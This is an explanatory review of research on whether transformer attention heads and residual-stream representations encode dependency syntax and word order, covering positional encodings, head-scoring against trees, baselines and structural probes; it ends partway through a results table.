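# Do attention heads in language models encode syntax and word order? The evidence from probing and patching

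## What would it mean for an attention head to encode syntax?

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to each word that could fill a gap in a text, usually the gap at the end. Chatbots use these probabilities to choose one word after another, and their sentences are almost always grammatical. Nobody writes grammar rules into these programs, so whatever grammar they have comes from training, in which an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts real text well. Since 2018, researchers have tried to find out what models learn in training. A model could learn to represent grammatical structure, or syntax, but it could also learn surface cues, which are properties such as the nearness of two words that often accompany structure but are not themselves structure.

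Much of the work concerns attention heads, the parts of a model that copy information from one word to another. Some researchers look at which words a head connects. Others train a second, much smaller model to extract grammatical facts from the first model's internal state, or change that state and see how the output changes. Most of the evidence comes from models that anyone can download, with up to about 12 billion parameters, and may not hold for the largest commercial systems.

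### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Before a model processes a text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Short common words like "cat" are usually single tokens. Much of the early research on syntax relies on BERT, whose list has 30,000 pieces (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018).

The model looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token (768 numbers in the smaller version of BERT). That vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and at any point it equals the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. What one layer writes stays available to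 later layers unless one of them cancels it. Because the vectors are long, they can hold different facts along different directions, where a direction is a line or small subspace along which some property varies. For example, one direction might separate singular nouns from plural ones.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are built as a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and then a feed-forward network transforms each token's vector separately. The search for syntax has concentrated on heads because grammatical relations hold between words, and in a standard transformer only the heads carry information between words. The smaller BERT model has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers, and the larger one has 384.

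### What a head computes

The transformer comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, who built it for machine translation. Each of its heads multiplies a token's vector by three matrices of learned numbers and so obtains three shorter vectors, the query, the key and the value. The query of one token and the key of another together determine how strongly the head connects the two. The value is the content available for copying. For a token *i* and another token *j*, the head computes a score and then an attention weight:

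$$s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\qquad\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}$$

The dot product $q_i\cdot k_j$ is large when the query and key point the same way. Dividing it by $\sqrt{d}$, where *d* is the number of entries in the query, keeps the scores from growing so large that training stalls. The softmax on the right makes every weight positive and makes the weights from each token sum to 1.

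In the sentence "The cat near the dogs sleeps", a head at the token "sleeps" might compute a score of 3 for "cat", 1 for "dogs" and 0 for each of the other four tokens, including "sleeps" itself. The exponentials of these scores are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, so after normalization the weights are 0.75 for "cat", 0.10 for "dogs" and just under 0.04 for each of the others. The head then adds up the tokens' values in these proportions, multiplies the sum by an output matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream of "sleeps".

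Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head copies from is separate from what it copies. Queries and keys determine the attention weights, while the content copied depends on the value and output matrices. A head with three quarters of its weight on "cat" could be copying the information that the noun is singular, that it names an animal, or almost nothing.

Models also differ in which tokens a head can attend to. In BERT, a head can attend to tokens on both sides. Devlin and colleagues trained it by selecting 15% of the tokens, hiding most of those, and having the model predict the originals from the words on either side. GPT and its successors are trained to predict the next token, so their heads must not have access to later tokens. Vaswani and colleagues had already introduced a mask that prevents this by setting the score of every later token to minus infinity, which the softmax turns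 into a weight of zero.

A left-to-right model has to choose between "sleep" and "sleeps" at the preceding token, "dogs", using that token's residual stream. A head that attends from "sleeps" back to "cat" may look like a subject finder, but because of the mask, it can't affect the choice of verb form, which was made at the earlier token. It could still help predict later words.

### How a transformer receives order

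The two formulas above don't refer to position. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (Li, 2026) expresses this as $\mathrm{Attn}(PX)=P\,\mathrm{Attn}(X)$, which means that shuffling the input tokens *X* by any permutation *P* shuffles the outputs in the same way and leaves them otherwise unchanged. In a two-way model with no other source of information about word order, the vector for "sleeps" would be identical in "The cat near the dogs sleeps" and in the ungrammatical "The dogs near the cat sleeps". Designers therefore have to add that information.

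One method is to learn a vector for each position and add it to the token's vector before the first layer. BERT and GPT-2 work this way. Vaswani and colleagues used fixed patterns of sine and cosine waves instead and found that learned vectors did about equally well.

Most open models since about 2022 use rotary embeddings, which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, introduced. The model splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. For a query at position *m* and a key at position *n*, with *R* for the rotation and θ for its speed,

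$$\big(R(m\theta)\,q\big)\cdot\big(R(n\theta)\,k\big)=q\cdot R\big((n-m)\theta\big)\,k$$

so the score depends on the positions only through their difference. Two words four positions apart get the same treatment at the start of a text and a thousand words in.

Rotary positional encodings rotate pairs of query and key dimensions at different speeds, and the fast rotations tell neighboring positions apart. According to *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024), certain heads in Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, use the fastest rotations to produce attention patterns that depend only on position. One of these heads, in the first layer, always attends to the previous token. Such a head connects the verb to its subject in "The cat sleeps", but in "The cat near the dogs sleeps" it connects the verb to "dogs", even though the subject is still "cat".

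Su and colleagues say that one advantage of their method is that the link between tokens weakens with distance. Li is more careful, noting that each rotation repeats periodically, so the score for a given head and pair of words doesn't necessarily fall as the distance grows.

The left-to-right mask itself gives a model information about word order. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained models with no position signal and measured their perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. A left-to-right model of 1.3 billion parameters reached 13.10, against 13.05 for the same model with learned position vectors. A two-way model like BERT failed without position vectors, reaching 147.18 against 4.06 with them.

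The causal mask provides information about word order because the first token can attend only to itself, while the tenth can attend to ten tokens. Haviv and colleagues conjecture that the model in effect counts the tokens available at each position. In the first layer, the last token still receives an unordered bag of words, but from the second layer on, each vector in that bag also depends on the tokens that came before it. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) makes the same distinction between causal attention, which can tell word orders apart without positional encodings, and two-way attention, which cannot.

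Some recent designs deliberately rely on effects like this. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, has no explicit position signal in its global attention layers, which span the whole text. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (Dawes, Alonso and colleagues, 2026) explains how such hybrids can still track relative position. Their other layers blend each token with the tokens shortly before it. If a layer averages over a window of 64 tokens, the averages for two adjacent tokens share 63 of their 64 inputs. Tokens further apart share fewer, and later heads can convert this falling similarity into a preference for recent tokens.

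The choice of position-encoding scheme affects what heads do. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, had 22 open models look up items in lists, such as which box holds the hat, and compared how often the answer followed an item's place in the list with how often it followed the words themselves. The ratio of place to words was at least 0.59 in all thirteen models that use the same kind of rotary embeddings throughout, and at most 0.53 in all nine that vary the positional signal between layers. The gap between the two groups is small, but a controlled comparison of models with 665 million parameters supports the same conclusion, since removing rotary embeddings from the global layers cut the ratio from 0.40 to 0.14. Although these tests used lists rather than sentences, it would be rash to assume that a positional head found in one family of models has a counterpart in another.

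All these schemes can make it easy for a head to favor nearby words. So when a head appears to follow grammar, the first explanation to rule out is that it simply favors nearby words.

They also concern only one meaning of "word order", the actual sequence of words in a sentence. The other meaning is a language's rule for that sequence. English puts the adjective before the noun ("black cat"), and French usually puts it after ("chat noir"). Position signals don't contain this rule, so a model has to learn it from text. A head that attends to the previous token has access to the sequence and works the same way in both languages.

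### Nearness and grammar in one sentence

Linguists often draw the grammar of a sentence as a dependency tree, which links every word but one to its governor, the word it depends on. (They call the governor the "head", which is easy to confuse with an attention head.) In "The cat near the dogs sleeps", "sleeps" is the one word without a governor.

| Word | Governor | Positions apart |
|---|---|---|
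| The | cat | 1 |
| cat | sleeps | 4 |
| near | dogs | 2 |
| the | dogs | 1 |
| dogs | cat | 3 |
| sleeps | none | – |

In this sentence, "cat" and "sleeps" have a linear distance of 4 positions but a tree distance of 1 link. "Dogs" and "sleeps" are adjacent, but their tree distance is 2 links because the path between them runs through "cat". A rule that picks the noun nearest the verb as its subject gives "dogs" and "sleep", while the grammatical rule gives "cat" and "sleeps". In "The cat sleeps", both rules give the same answer. Such sentences are common in ordinary text, so a high average score on ordinary text is little evidence for one rule over the other.

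The tree follows the Universal Dependencies convention, which attaches "near" to "dogs". Some other schemes attach "dogs" to "near" and "near" to "cat", which puts "dogs" 3 links from the verb. In *A Primer in BERTology*, a survey of over 150 studies of BERT, Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020) note that the choice of formalism affects what researchers find.

Researchers grade methods that predict trees by attachment score, the share of a tree's links that the method recovers. The unlabeled attachment score (UAS) counts a link only if the method also identifies which word governs the other. The undirected version (UUAS) ignores direction. A method that uses no grammar and always picks the next word as the governor gets "The" and "the" right, so it scores 2 out of 5 on both measures. If it picks the previous word instead, it links the same pairs of words, so its UUAS is still 2 out of 5,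 but its UAS is zero because every direction is wrong. An attachment score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of a simple neighbor rule on the same sentences.

Minimal pairs test a model's behavior rather than whether it encodes syntax trees. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The cat near the dogs sleeps" and "The cat near the dogs sleep". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. In this example, "dogs" is an attractor, a noun between the subject and verb that may mislead the model about agreement.

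### Three claims of rising strength

Saying that a head "encodes syntax" can mean that it puts its largest attention weights on pairs of words that a dependency tree links. Vaswani and colleagues wrote in 2017, based on examples they had inspected, that many of their heads "appear to exhibit behavior related to the syntactic and semantic structure" of sentences. A stronger claim is that the model's activations, its internal vectors, contain grammatical information in a form that can be read out. Researchers test this with a probe, a small model trained to predict a property, such as a word's governor, from activations while the language model stays frozen. The best-known example is the structural probe, which is designed to recover whole trees. The strongest claim is that the model uses the information, so that its output would change if the information did.

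A head's attention pattern can match a syntactic relation without its output carrying readable information about that relation. The best match among 144 heads may be partly due to chance, or the head may favor a distance at which the relation often occurs. Even a head that singles out subjects may not write any information about them to its output. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) points out that attention weights leave out the size of the vectors they multiply. For example, a weight of 0.75 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes less than a weight of 0.10 on a vector of length 2.

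A probe can also read information that the model doesn't use. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports a probe on an untrained left-to-right model with random parameters, which received random vectors as input. The probe could still estimate each token's position, and it was more accurate the more layers the model had. The position information was a by-product of the causal mask, and the model had no task in which to use it. Probing for syntax raises a further worry, because the probe trains on correct trees and may learn from them what the language model lacks.

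Haviv and colleagues could also read positions from their trained model with a probe. They then shuffled the words before a randomly chosen token and measured the model's loss on that token, which is higher when the model predicts worse. The loss rose from about 4 to about 11, so word order clearly matters to this model's predictions. It is less clear whether the predictions depend on the same internal signal that the probe picked up, because shuffling the input changes everything the model computes from it.

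To find out whether a model uses grammatical information, researchers have to intervene on its activations. They can remove a component's contribution (ablation) or copy an activation from one run of the model into another (activation patching). They need these tests even when no single head shows a clear pattern, because the model may use grammatical information that is spread across several heads.

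Interventions also have weaknesses. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a patch can activate a pathway that is normally inactive, and that a result is weak evidence until it holds across different words, sentence patterns and distractors. Suppose a head carries the singular number of "cat" to "dogs" in "The cat near the dogs sleeps", and the model picks "sleep" when the head is removed. The head might be tracking the subject, or it might equally be tracking the first noun, since "cat" is both. Testing the head on a sentence like "Near the dogs the cat sleeps", where the first noun is not the subject, would help tell the two apart.

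## Do attention heads link words that are grammatically related?

The most direct way to look for syntax in an attention head is to compare its attention weights with a dependency tree. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) did this for all 144 heads of the smaller BERT model, and most later studies use some version of its test.

### Scoring a head against a tree

Clark and colleagues ran BERT on Wall Street Journal sentences annotated with dependency trees, which link whole words. BERT's heads link tokens, and the tokenizer splits about 8% of the words in these sentences into several tokens, so the researchers first converted token-to-token attention weights into word-to-word weights. They summed the attention to a split word over its tokens and averaged the attention from it, which keeps the total attention from each word at 1.

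The second step is to take, for each word, the other word to which it gives the most weight as the head's prediction. A head's score on determiners is how often the prediction for each "the" and "a" in the corpus is the noun that governs it. Clark and colleagues scored every head on each relation separately, both from dependent to governor and from governor to dependent.

The last step is a comparison with a rule that uses no grammar. Clark and colleagues used a fixed-offset rule, which ignores the words and always picks the word a set number of positions away. For each relation they used the offset that works best. Some of their scores, in percent:

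| Relation | Example (dependent, governor) | Best head | Fixed-offset rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | the, cat | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object | fish, eats | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Passive auxiliary | was, eaten | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Object of a preposition | dogs, near | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Adjective | old, cat | 75.6 | 68.3 |
| Noun compound | cat, food | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| Subject | cat, sleeps | 58.5 | 45.5 |
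| All relations | – | 34.5 | 26.3 |

For direct objects, the best head finds the verb 86.8% of the time, far more often than a rule that always picks the word at a fixed offset, because articles and adjectives often come between a verb and its object. For noun compounds, the best head does about as well as the rule, and it may only be attending to the next word. For subjects, which a model needs to identify to choose between "sleep" and "sleeps", the best head is right only 58.5% of the time. No head does well on every relation. The best one overall finds 34.5% of governors, compared with 26.3% for always picking the next word.

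One head in layer 4 scores highest for adjectives, noun compounds, auxiliaries and passive auxiliaries, so it would be too simple to label the best head for each relation "the adjective head" or "the object head". In English, all four kinds of dependent usually stand before their governor. The head does more than attend to the next word, since it scores twice as high as the fixed-offset rule on passive auxiliaries. It may be better described as linking a word to the main word of its phrase. Limisiewicz, Rosa and Mareček (2020), in *Universal Dependencies According to BERT*, reached a similar view of multilingual BERT, where adjectives, auxiliaries and determiners shared heads in every language they tried except Japanese. The accuracy for a relation also doesn't measure what the head does at words outside that relation.

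For nearly every relation Clark and colleagues report, the dependent attends to the governor and not the reverse. They point out that each word has one governor but may have several dependents. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, conjecture from this that models treat a relation as the task of finding a dependent's governor.

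### From single links to whole trees

If different heads specialize in different relations, then the model's overall match with the tree should show up only when someone combines them. Clark and colleagues trained a small classifier to do so. It estimates the probability that word *i* governs word *j* from the weights between the two words in all 144 heads:

$$p(i\mid j)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{144} w_k\,a^{(k)}_{ij}+u_k\,a^{(k)}_{ji}\Big)$$

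Here $a^{(k)}_{ij}$ is the attention weight from word *i* to word *j* in head *k*. The classifier learns only $w_k$ and $u_k$, 288 numbers in all, while BERT stays frozen. This version reached 61 UAS. A second version also receives a ready-made vector for each of the two words, so it can rely on different heads for different words. For "the" and "cat", it can give most of the weight to the determiner head. The second version reached 77 UAS.

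Part of the 77 comes from the word vectors and the distance between the two words. Clark and colleagues trained a small network on the same vectors and distance, without attention weights, and it reached 58, so BERT's attention adds about 19 points. The classifier that scored 77 reached only 30 on a BERT with random attention parameters, so the architecture alone doesn't supply the structure. That classifier learned from correct trees, however, so its score measures how much of a tree a trained classifier can extract from the weights, rather than how much the weights show by themselves.

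Limisiewicz and colleagues needed much less supervision. They used annotated sentences only to choose heads, up to four per relation and direction, and then averaged the chosen heads' attention weights without training anything. An algorithm used these averages to build the tree whose links had the greatest total weight. The trees scored 52.0 UAS, against 37.4 with a single head per relation and 35.5 for a chain in which each word attaches to its neighbor. Averaging helps partly because different heads cover different distances within the same relation. One head linked adjectives to nouns up to two positions away, and another linked them across longer gaps, as in "a stable, green economy".

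*Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* (Htut et al., 2019) tested heads in the larger BERT model and in RoBERTa, which has the same design but was trained longer on more text. The results for single relations matched earlier findings. BERT's best head for objects scored 86.4%, against 40.5% for the best offset. But when the study built a full tree from each head's weights, the best trees were only slightly better than a chain of neighboring words, even though the method was given the correct root. Htut and colleagues concluded that some heads in these models specialize in particular relations, but none parses whole sentences.

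English is convenient for such tests because its word order is rigid and related words are often a predictable distance apart. So Ravishankar, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Attention Can Reflect Syntactic Structure (If You Let It)*, tested multilingual BERT on 1,000 parallel sentences in each of 18 languages. They compared the tree from the best single head with a baseline that links every pair of neighboring words. The head's UUAS was 47 against the baseline's 36 in English and 53 against 40 in Czech, but only 41 against 40 in French and Italian and 42 against 41 in Chinese. Because they chose the best of 144 heads using the same sentences they scored it on, a one-point lead could easily be luck.

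Ravishankar and colleagues then trained the model further on correct trees. The best head's score rose to 71 in English and 77 in Spanish, but fell to 38 in Chinese. Attention heads can evidently encode most of a tree when trained on trees, but ordinary training on text doesn't seem to produce such a head.

### Heads that follow position

Some heads clearly follow position. In BERT, Clark and colleagues found four heads that on average put more than half their attention on the previous token, and five that do the same with the next token. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019), a study of translation models, proposes calling a head positional if its largest weight falls on the same relative position at least 90% of the time. It proposes calling a head syntactic if, for some grammatical relation, the head finds the related word at least 10% more accurately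 than always choosing the word at the best fixed distance. By that standard, BERT has no syntactic head for noun compounds.

Voita and colleagues also found that how well a head tracks syntax depends on the model's training data. In an English-to-Russian model trained on film subtitles, the best head found a verb's subject 77% of the time, compared with 45% for the best fixed offset from the verb. In the same kind of model trained on a standard translation dataset, the figures were 45% and 35%. The researchers suspect that the datasets differ because 91% of subjects in the standard one are in the third person, compared with 47% in the subtitles, which makes identifying the subject more useful for translating subtitles.

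Only a limited number of heads could be syntactic. In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) labeled some 400 attention patterns by hand and trained a classifier to sort the rest. Many patterns showed only attention to neighboring tokens, special tokens, or both. Between 32% and 61% of the patterns, depending on the task the model was fine-tuned for, fell into a mixed class that might carry richer structure. The researchers stress that this is an upper bound on the share of patterns that do.

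Comparing languages with different word orders is one way to separate grammar from position. Hindi puts the verb last, so objects and modifiers often come between it and its subject. Always picking the word at the best fixed distance finds only 10% of subject links in Hindi, against 39% in English. Yet Ravishankar and colleagues found that one head in layer 3 of multilingual BERT recovers 52% of subject links in Hindi and 60% in English. A head that followed a fixed distance should have recovered no more than about 10% in Hindi.

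Another way is to leave out neighboring words, as Sashida, Kojima and colleagues (2026) did in *Revealing Redundant Syntax in Large Language Models through Multi-Hop Dependency Paths*. They applied the test to three left-to-right models, GPT-2 XL, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B. Because a word in these models can't attend to later words, the researchers ignored which word governs which and counted a hit whenever the later word gave its largest attention weight to the earlier one. For each relation, they report the share of pairs for which the best head scored a hit.

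They also scored paths of two links. In "The cat near the dogs sleeps", *nmod* links "cat" to "dogs" and *case* links "dogs" to "near", so the path *nmod+case* runs from "cat" to "near". In "He sat on the chair", *obl* links "sat" to "chair", and *obl+case* runs from "sat" to "on". In each cell of the table, the first number is the score on all pairs and the second is the score when pairs of neighboring words are left out.

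| Link or path | Example pair | Share of pairs that are neighbors | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nmod+case | cat, near | 85% | 0.764 / 0.373 | 0.829 / 0.415 | 0.788 / 0.440 |
| obl+case | sat, on | 48% | 0.711 / 0.566 | 0.695 / 0.488 | 0.626 / 0.563 |
| case | chair, on | 39% | 0.463 / 0.313 | 0.737 / 0.680 | 0.486 / 0.465 |
| obl | sat, chair | 2% | 0.405 / 0.407 | 0.311 / 0.314 | 0.266 / 0.262 |

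On the path *nmod+case*, the best heads in the three models score 0.76 to 0.83 across all pairs. But 5,861 of the 6,883 pairs are neighbors, so a rule that always picks the previous word would score higher, at about 0.85. Without the neighbors, GPT-2 XL's score falls to 0.373. GPT-2 XL scores 0.947 on another path, which joins "going" to "to" in phrases like "going to get better", but this may also reflect word position, since the two words are usually adjacent.

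The score for linking a preposition to its noun falls much less in Llama 3, from 0.737 to 0.680. Sashida and colleagues take the scores that stay high as evidence that some heads track structure beyond the previous word. That is reasonable, but they removed only pairs of adjacent words. In "on the chair", the preposition is two positions before its noun, so a head that always attends two positions back would still link them correctly. Their tables include no fixed-offset score for the remaining pairs, so it isn't clear how close to 0.680 such a head could score.

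Scores for subjects were low in all three models, at about 0.37, while BERT-large reached 0.671. Part of that difference comes from the scoring, because words in BERT can attend in both directions, and Sashida and colleagues counted a hit for BERT if either word in the pair attended most strongly to the other.

A head could beat a fixed-offset rule by a wide margin by using the words themselves, which the rule cannot do. For example, a head that links each noun to the nearest verb on its left would find most English objects, at any distance, without representing a syntax tree. The closest control is a network that Clark and colleagues trained on word vectors and distances, which scored 58 UAS, compared with 77 for the version with attention. That comparison covers the heads together, and these studies have no comparable control for the individual head that scores 86.8% on objects.

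### Resting places and what a head copies

Much of BERT's attention goes to special tokens rather than words. BERT's input has a separator token after each segment of text, and Clark and colleagues found that more than half of all attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to these tokens. If attention were spread evenly, the separators would get about 1/64 of it. Clark and colleagues excluded special tokens when determining each head's prediction. This changed most heads' accuracy very little, but a head with 0.95 of its weight on the separator and 0.03 on the verb counts as predicting the verb.

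Their explanation is that a head attends to the separator when its function doesn't apply to the current word. In the head that links objects to their verbs, words other than nouns mostly attend to the separator. From layer 5 upward, changing the attention weight on the separator would also barely change BERT's output. If this explanation is right, attention to the separator is consistent with the syntactic interpretation, because a head that is specific to objects should be inactive on other words.

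Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, tested this explanation by measuring how much heads copy. They multiplied each attention weight by the length of the vector it applies to. For separators, heavier weights tended to apply to shorter vectors (rank correlation −0.69), so BERT's heads attend to the separator a great deal but copy little from it.

The same measurement partly addresses the complaint that attention weights don't account for content. For ordinary words, Kobayashi and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.06 between weight and length, so the weights aren't systematically misleading about how much a head copies. Very common words do have shorter vectors than rare ones, but this barely affects a result like the 94.3% for determiners, because that head copies from the noun to "the".

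Taking vector length into account can even improve the match with human annotation. Kobayashi and colleagues used attention in a German-to-English translation model to match each translated word to its source word. The error rate in the best layer was 29.8% using attention weights alone and 25.0% using the weights combined with vector length. They didn't test this on dependency links, and a vector's length doesn't show what information it contains.

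Heads in left-to-right models also have a token they attend to by default, usually the first in the text. Sashida and colleagues took the largest weight over all the available tokens, so their test mostly counts a head as wrong when it defaults to the first token. This probably makes the scores of the three newer models too low. The default matters more for their interventions, in which disabling the best-scoring heads hurt the models' grammar more than disabling random ones.

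A related criticism is that researchers can often change attention weights a good deal without changing a model's prediction. Clark and colleagues reply that they wanted to know what the model has learned, and that a head that has learned a relation is interesting even if the model doesn't always use it. This is a fair defense of the claim that heads link related words, but it doesn't show what the model uses those links for.

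### Whose grammar?

A head's score can also be lower because its links differ from the annotators' convention. In phrases like "the cat's food", the Stanford scheme used for the Wall Street Journal sentences links "cat" to "food", while the best head in BERT links "'s" to "food". Clark and colleagues counted the head's link as correct.

Limisiewicz and colleagues went further and changed the annotation. In "cat is an animal", the Universal Dependencies scheme makes "animal" the root of the tree, but they made "is" the root. They also treated "there" in "there is a spoon" as a subject and linked the items of a list in a chain. With these changes, the accuracy of their combined heads on subjects rose from 70.1% to 76.0%. They had chosen the changes after looking at BERT's attention, so some improvement is unsurprising. Still, the original scheme made BERT's heads look somewhat less grammatical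 than they are.

The choice of scheme also affects which words are joined by a path of two links. The Stanford scheme attaches "near" directly to "cat", so what Sashida and colleagues call a path of two links was a single link for Clark and colleagues, who found that BERT's best head for it scored 66.7%, compared with 61.8% for the previous-word rule. High scores on these paths are therefore weak evidence that models use larger units than linguists do. Sashida and colleagues acknowledge that a single link in one scheme can be a path in another, and they used the same scheme throughout.

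### Could the best head be a lucky pick?

With 144 or 384 heads to choose from, one may match a relation by chance. To measure this effect, Htut and colleagues ran the same search on a BERT-large with random parameters. Its best head scored 12.9% on objects and 16.8% on subjects, compared with 86.4% and 60.7% after training. Chance remains a good explanation for a narrow lead like the one on noun compounds, but not for the leads on objects or determiners.

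Limisiewicz and colleagues used a stricter safeguard, choosing heads on sentences from the European Parliament and testing them on news and Wikipedia text. The head for objects still scored 84.9%, against 39.2% for the best offset. Ten annotated sentences were enough to pick heads that beat the offset on relations within a clause. Picking heads for relations between clauses took more data, and their scores stayed low, with 26.3% for adverbial clauses such as "because I forgot".

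Changes during training provide another kind of evidence. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, trained BERT several times from different random starting points and applied the head test at intervals. The match between heads and trees rose abruptly during a sharp fall in the model's prediction error. Shortly afterward, the models' scores jumped on BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 English minimal pairs. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, saw the same sequence in left-to-right models, after about 2 billion tokens of training in the Pythia family and 64 million in small GPT-2 models of their own. If the match were just a coincidence among hundreds of heads, we wouldn't expect it to appear so abruptly, or just before the grammar scores rise.

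The sequence could still be a coincidence, so Chen and colleagues added a penalty to the training objective that grew with the largest attention weight between grammatically linked words. With this penalty, the heads never came to match the trees, and BLiMP scores never jumped. This is stronger evidence than any accuracy figure that the links matter for learning grammar. But the penalty doesn't isolate grammar, because words linked in a tree also tend to be the most informative about each other's meaning, and the penalized models became worse at predicting text in general.

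Closer alignment between attention and grammar doesn't always make a model better. When Chen and colleagues rewarded attention between linked words instead of penalizing it, the model improved faster at first but ended up worse than a normally trained one. Penalizing this attention for only the first 3,000 steps produced a better model at 100,000 steps than no penalty did. Among ordinary models that differed only in their random starting point, those whose heads matched syntax trees more closely were no better at grammar.

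## Can a sentence's tree be read from the residual stream?

No single attention head in BERT links all the words of a sentence as a dependency tree does. But all the heads write to the residual stream, so their combined outputs could still encode the whole tree. Hewitt and Manning (2019) devised the best-known test of this idea in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*.

### Finding a tree in distances

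Hewitt and Manning used distance to relate a tree, whose links are either present or absent, to the continuous numbers in the residual stream. Anyone who knows the tree distance between every pair of words can redraw the tree by joining the pairs at distance 1. So if distances between word vectors matched tree distances, the vectors would contain the tree.

The full vectors are unlikely to match, because they also carry meaning, position and much else. The structural probe is therefore a matrix *B* that maps each word's vector to a new point and can discard whatever has nothing to do with the tree. Training adjusts *B* until the squared distances between the points come as close as possible to the tree distances:

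$$\min_B\;\sum_{s}\frac{1}{|s|^2}\sum_{i,j}\Big|\,d_s(i,j)-\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2\,\Big|$$

Here $h_i$ is the vector of word *i* after some layer, averaged over its tokens if the tokenizer split the word, and $d_s(i,j)$ is the tree distance between words *i* and *j* in sentence *s*. Dividing by the square of the sentence's length keeps long sentences, which contain more pairs, from dominating. The same *B* has to work for every sentence.

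To predict the tree of a new sentence, the probe computes the squared distance between every pair of words. The predicted tree is the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. These links have no direction, so Hewitt and Manning evaluated the tree with the undirected unlabeled attachment score (UUAS).

### Why the distance is squared

In "The cat sleeps", "The" depends on "cat" and "cat" depends on "sleeps". Suppose *B* maps the three words to the points (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1). The squared distances are then

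$$\lVert \text{The}-\text{cat}\rVert^2=1,\qquad \lVert \text{cat}-\text{sleeps}\rVert^2=1,\qquad \lVert \text{The}-\text{sleeps}\rVert^2=1^2+1^2=2,$$

which are exactly the tree distances. The plain distance between "The" and "sleeps" is about 1.41, which matches nothing in the tree.

Hewitt and Manning had found that squared distances worked better but didn't know why. Coenen, Reif and colleagues gave a reason in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019). They placed the root of the tree at the origin and every other word one unit from its governor, in a direction perpendicular to all the other links. A path of *m* links is then *m* perpendicular unit steps, so by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distance between its ends is *m*. Any tree of *n* words fits exactly into *n* − 1 dimensions this way.

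Plain distances cannot match distances in the tree when a word has three or more links. In "The cat near the dogs sleeps", "cat" is linked to "The", "dogs" and "sleeps". Each of these words is one link from "cat" and two links from the other two. With plain distances, any two of them would have to lie on opposite sides of "cat", which is impossible for three words. Squared distances can match the tree if the three words lie one unit from "cat" in perpendicular directions, because the squared distance between any two of them is then 2.

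Coenen and colleagues add that a model could approximate this geometry by placing each word at its governor's position plus a random unit step, because random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The heads that attend from a dependent to its governor could copy that position. This is only a possible mechanism, and a probe's score can't confirm that a model uses it.

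BERT's vectors deviate from the ideal in regular ways. Coenen and colleagues found that the average squared length of a link in BERT-large, which should always be 1, ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5 depending on the type of link. Prepositions were also closer than expected to the words they relate to. The probe therefore picks up something besides the linguists' tree, possibly how closely words belong together.

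### A sentence that separates the tree from the order

"The cat sleeps" is a good illustration of the geometry but a useless test of syntax. Its linear distances are also 1, 1 and 2, so a model that recorded nothing except word positions could produce the same three points. The running example is more informative:

| Pair in "The cat near the dogs sleeps" | Linear distance | Tree distance |
|---|---|---|
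| cat, sleeps | 4 | 1 |
| cat, dogs | 3 | 1 |
| dogs, sleeps | 1 | 2 |
| cat, near | 1 | 2 |
| The, sleeps | 5 | 2 |

A probe that recovered only word positions would do no better than the neighbor rule, which finds 2 of the 5 links. To find all five, a probe has to place "sleeps" nearer to "cat" than to "dogs".

Hewitt tried sentences of this kind in a blog post, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*. He took four sentences with more and more plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb, and the probe on BERT-large kept subject and verb close together in all of them. It did so even when he changed the verb to the incorrect plural form, so it wasn't just matching the verb to a noun of the same number. The trees had other errors, such as "the" attached to a verb. Four sentences are too few for a proper test, and in a larger set, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) found in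 *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* that probes often attach the verb to the noun beside it.

### The original scores

Hewitt and Manning trained and tested their probes on Wall Street Journal sentences. Besides BERT, they probed ELMo, a slightly older language model built from recurrent networks, which process words one after another and have no attention heads. The table also gives the rank correlation between predicted and true distances, which covers all pairs of words, whereas UUAS depends mostly on short distances.

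| Source of the vectors | UUAS | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of neighboring words (no vectors) | 48.9 | 0.58 |
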